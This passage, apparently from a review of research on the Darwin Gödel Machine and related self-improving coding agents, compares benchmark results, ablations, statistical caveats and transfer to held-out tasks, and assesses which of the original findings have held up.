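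DGM-H started with an advantage because its initial editor had the partial viewing, string replacement, insertion and undo commands that the DGM had to add during its Polyglot search.

### The DGM outside coding

*Hyperagents* also ran the original DGM on two tasks outside coding. In one, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that a simulated robot learns to maximise. All methods started from the same agent, which scored 0.0 on paper review and 0.060 on robot rewards. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% intervals.

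| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| DGM, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| DGM-H, fixed modifier | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |

The original DGM made no progress on either task, because its instructions for improvement were about coding agents. After people rewrote those instructions for the new tasks, the DGM improved greatly. DGM-H had higher medians than this adapted version, but the differences were not statistically significant.

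The result is also relevant to the coding experiments, where every ablation kept o1's diagnosis. The same archive and self-modification worked only with suitable instructions, so the human-written diagnosis prompt may be responsible for a good deal of the original gains, although only an experiment on coding tasks could show how much.

DGM-H's own ablations agree with the DGM's. *Hyperagents* reports that the full system significantly outperformed both reduced versions on both tasks. The evidence is weaker than "p < 0.05" may suggest, because with five pairs of runs, the exact two-sided form of the paper's test can't give a value below 0.0625. The reported values must come from a one-sided test, an approximation or some other pairing of the data.

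The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. A median of zero on this task may mean only that most runs never fixed the formatting problem. The ablations are useful evidence that an archive and an improving modifier help in some settings, but they don't repeat the DGM's coding ablations.

*Hyperagents* also comes closer than HGM's correlations to isolating modification skill. Its metric, improvement@k, is the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best of up to k new agents produced by one fixed modifier. The new task was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and k was 50.

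Modifiers from the hand-adapted DGM runs produced a median improvement of 0.0, compared with 0.630 for those from DGM-H. Nearly all of DGM-H's improvement came from the part that writes changes. Moving only that part to the new task gave 0.620, while moving only the part that solves tasks gave 0.100.

The DGM's agents had thus become much better at paper review and robot rewards without becoming measurably better at improving agents for a new task. This is good evidence that one skill can improve without the other outside coding. It is weaker evidence about coding, where solving a task and modifying an agent are much more alike, and Zhang and colleagues made their assumption only for coding. The starting grader also had a formatting problem that a modifier had to fix before it could show any improvement.

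### Stronger models and simpler scaffolds

Newer models leave less room for a search to improve their SWE-bench scores. The table combines results for the DGM and HGM, including an HGM run from *Mendel Gödel Machine*.

| Search | Model solving the tasks | Tasks | Start | End | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| DGM, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 53.3% | 13.3 |
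| HGM, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8.2 |
| HGM, *Mendel Gödel Machine* | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5.0 |

The searches had different budgets, so the fall in gains doesn't come only from the models. Polyglot is also an exception to this fall, since HGM raised the same Qwen model's score there from 50.8% to 77.9%. The initial agent in the 500-task search had only a Bash tool but already scored higher than the original DGM's best agent.

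Simple human-written scaffolds have also benefited from newer models. With Sonnet 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent, solved 70.6% of SWE-bench. The DGM-style search by Weng and colleagues ended with the same model and scored 56.7%, while their own method scored 71.0%, about the same as mini-SWE-agent. The DGM-style search therefore fell well short of a very simple agent, although the original DGM had nearly matched the best open-source agent of its time. The exact gap is uncertain if the search's score covers only 60 tasks.

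Xia and colleagues report that Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own scaffold during each task and needs no search in advance, outperforms leading human-designed agents. Their DGM cost figures come from earlier papers, so these figures aren't another test of the DGM.

### Results on tasks outside the search

Unlike the DGM, HGM was tested on SWE-bench tasks that its search never used. Wang and colleagues ran the best agent from the 500-task search on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, 93 of which are also in the Verified set. On the other 207, the agent scored 40.1% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. The gain was 11 tasks, or 5.3 points, with a 95% range of about −4 to 15 points. With the same model, the human-built SWE-agent solved one task fewer than HGM's agent.

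The estimated gain of 5.3 points is about two thirds of the 8.2-point gain on the tasks used in the search. This is consistent with HGM's improvements being real but somewhat overstated by its search score. The DGM's 30-point gain could shrink in a similar way, but HGM's result can't show by how much.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* found that HGM's agents transferred in much the same way as the DGM's. A scaffold that HGM evolved on SWE-bench raised scores with two other models, from 50.0% to 60.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 45.0% to 70.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A scaffold that HGM evolved on Polyglot did little for larger projects, where scores fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro and rose from 41.7% to 43.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

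These samples are small, but two different search methods have produced agents that transferred well from SWE-bench and poorly from Polyglot. Polyglot doesn't have to produce narrow agents, however, since the Mendel Gödel Machine's own agent also evolved there and scored 26.7% and 55.0% on the same two tests. Its search combined evidence from several tasks or agents before making a change. Neither that search nor HGM's showed agents the private tests or their results, so related methods can raise scores without the information that o1 received in the DGM.

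### Which findings have held up

Recent surveys mostly group the DGM with related methods without examining its evidence. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places it alongside HGM and Live-SWE-agent, and a survey in the appendix of *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it the first practical Gödel machine built on foundation models. *SWE-EVO* (2025), which introduces another coding benchmark, is more critical, warning that such agents usually need expensive searches on known benchmarks and may not generalise well to other models or kinds of issue. The transfer results support this concern more for agents evolved on Polyglot than for those evolved on SWE-bench.

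The central finding, that a model can raise an agent's coding scores by repeatedly rewriting its scaffold, has held up best. Two groups that included no DGM authors obtained higher scores from new DGM searches, and several related systems also improved. SICA did not use the DGM's open-ended search, yet Darzi and colleagues list its score as rising from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

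Three other claims now look weaker. An agent's benchmark score seems to be only a rough guide to whether it should be used to produce descendants. The effect found in the self-modification ablation on SWE-bench can no longer be clearly distinguished from sampling error. Weng and colleagues, using newer models, did not reproduce the DGM's near-tie with a good human-built agent.

None of these studies repeats the original SWE-bench search with the same model and 80 iterations, so there is still no estimate of how much its result varies from run to run. None reruns the fixed-modifier, no-archive or greedy variants of the DGM on coding tasks. The best agent from the original search has also not been tested on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the search did not use.
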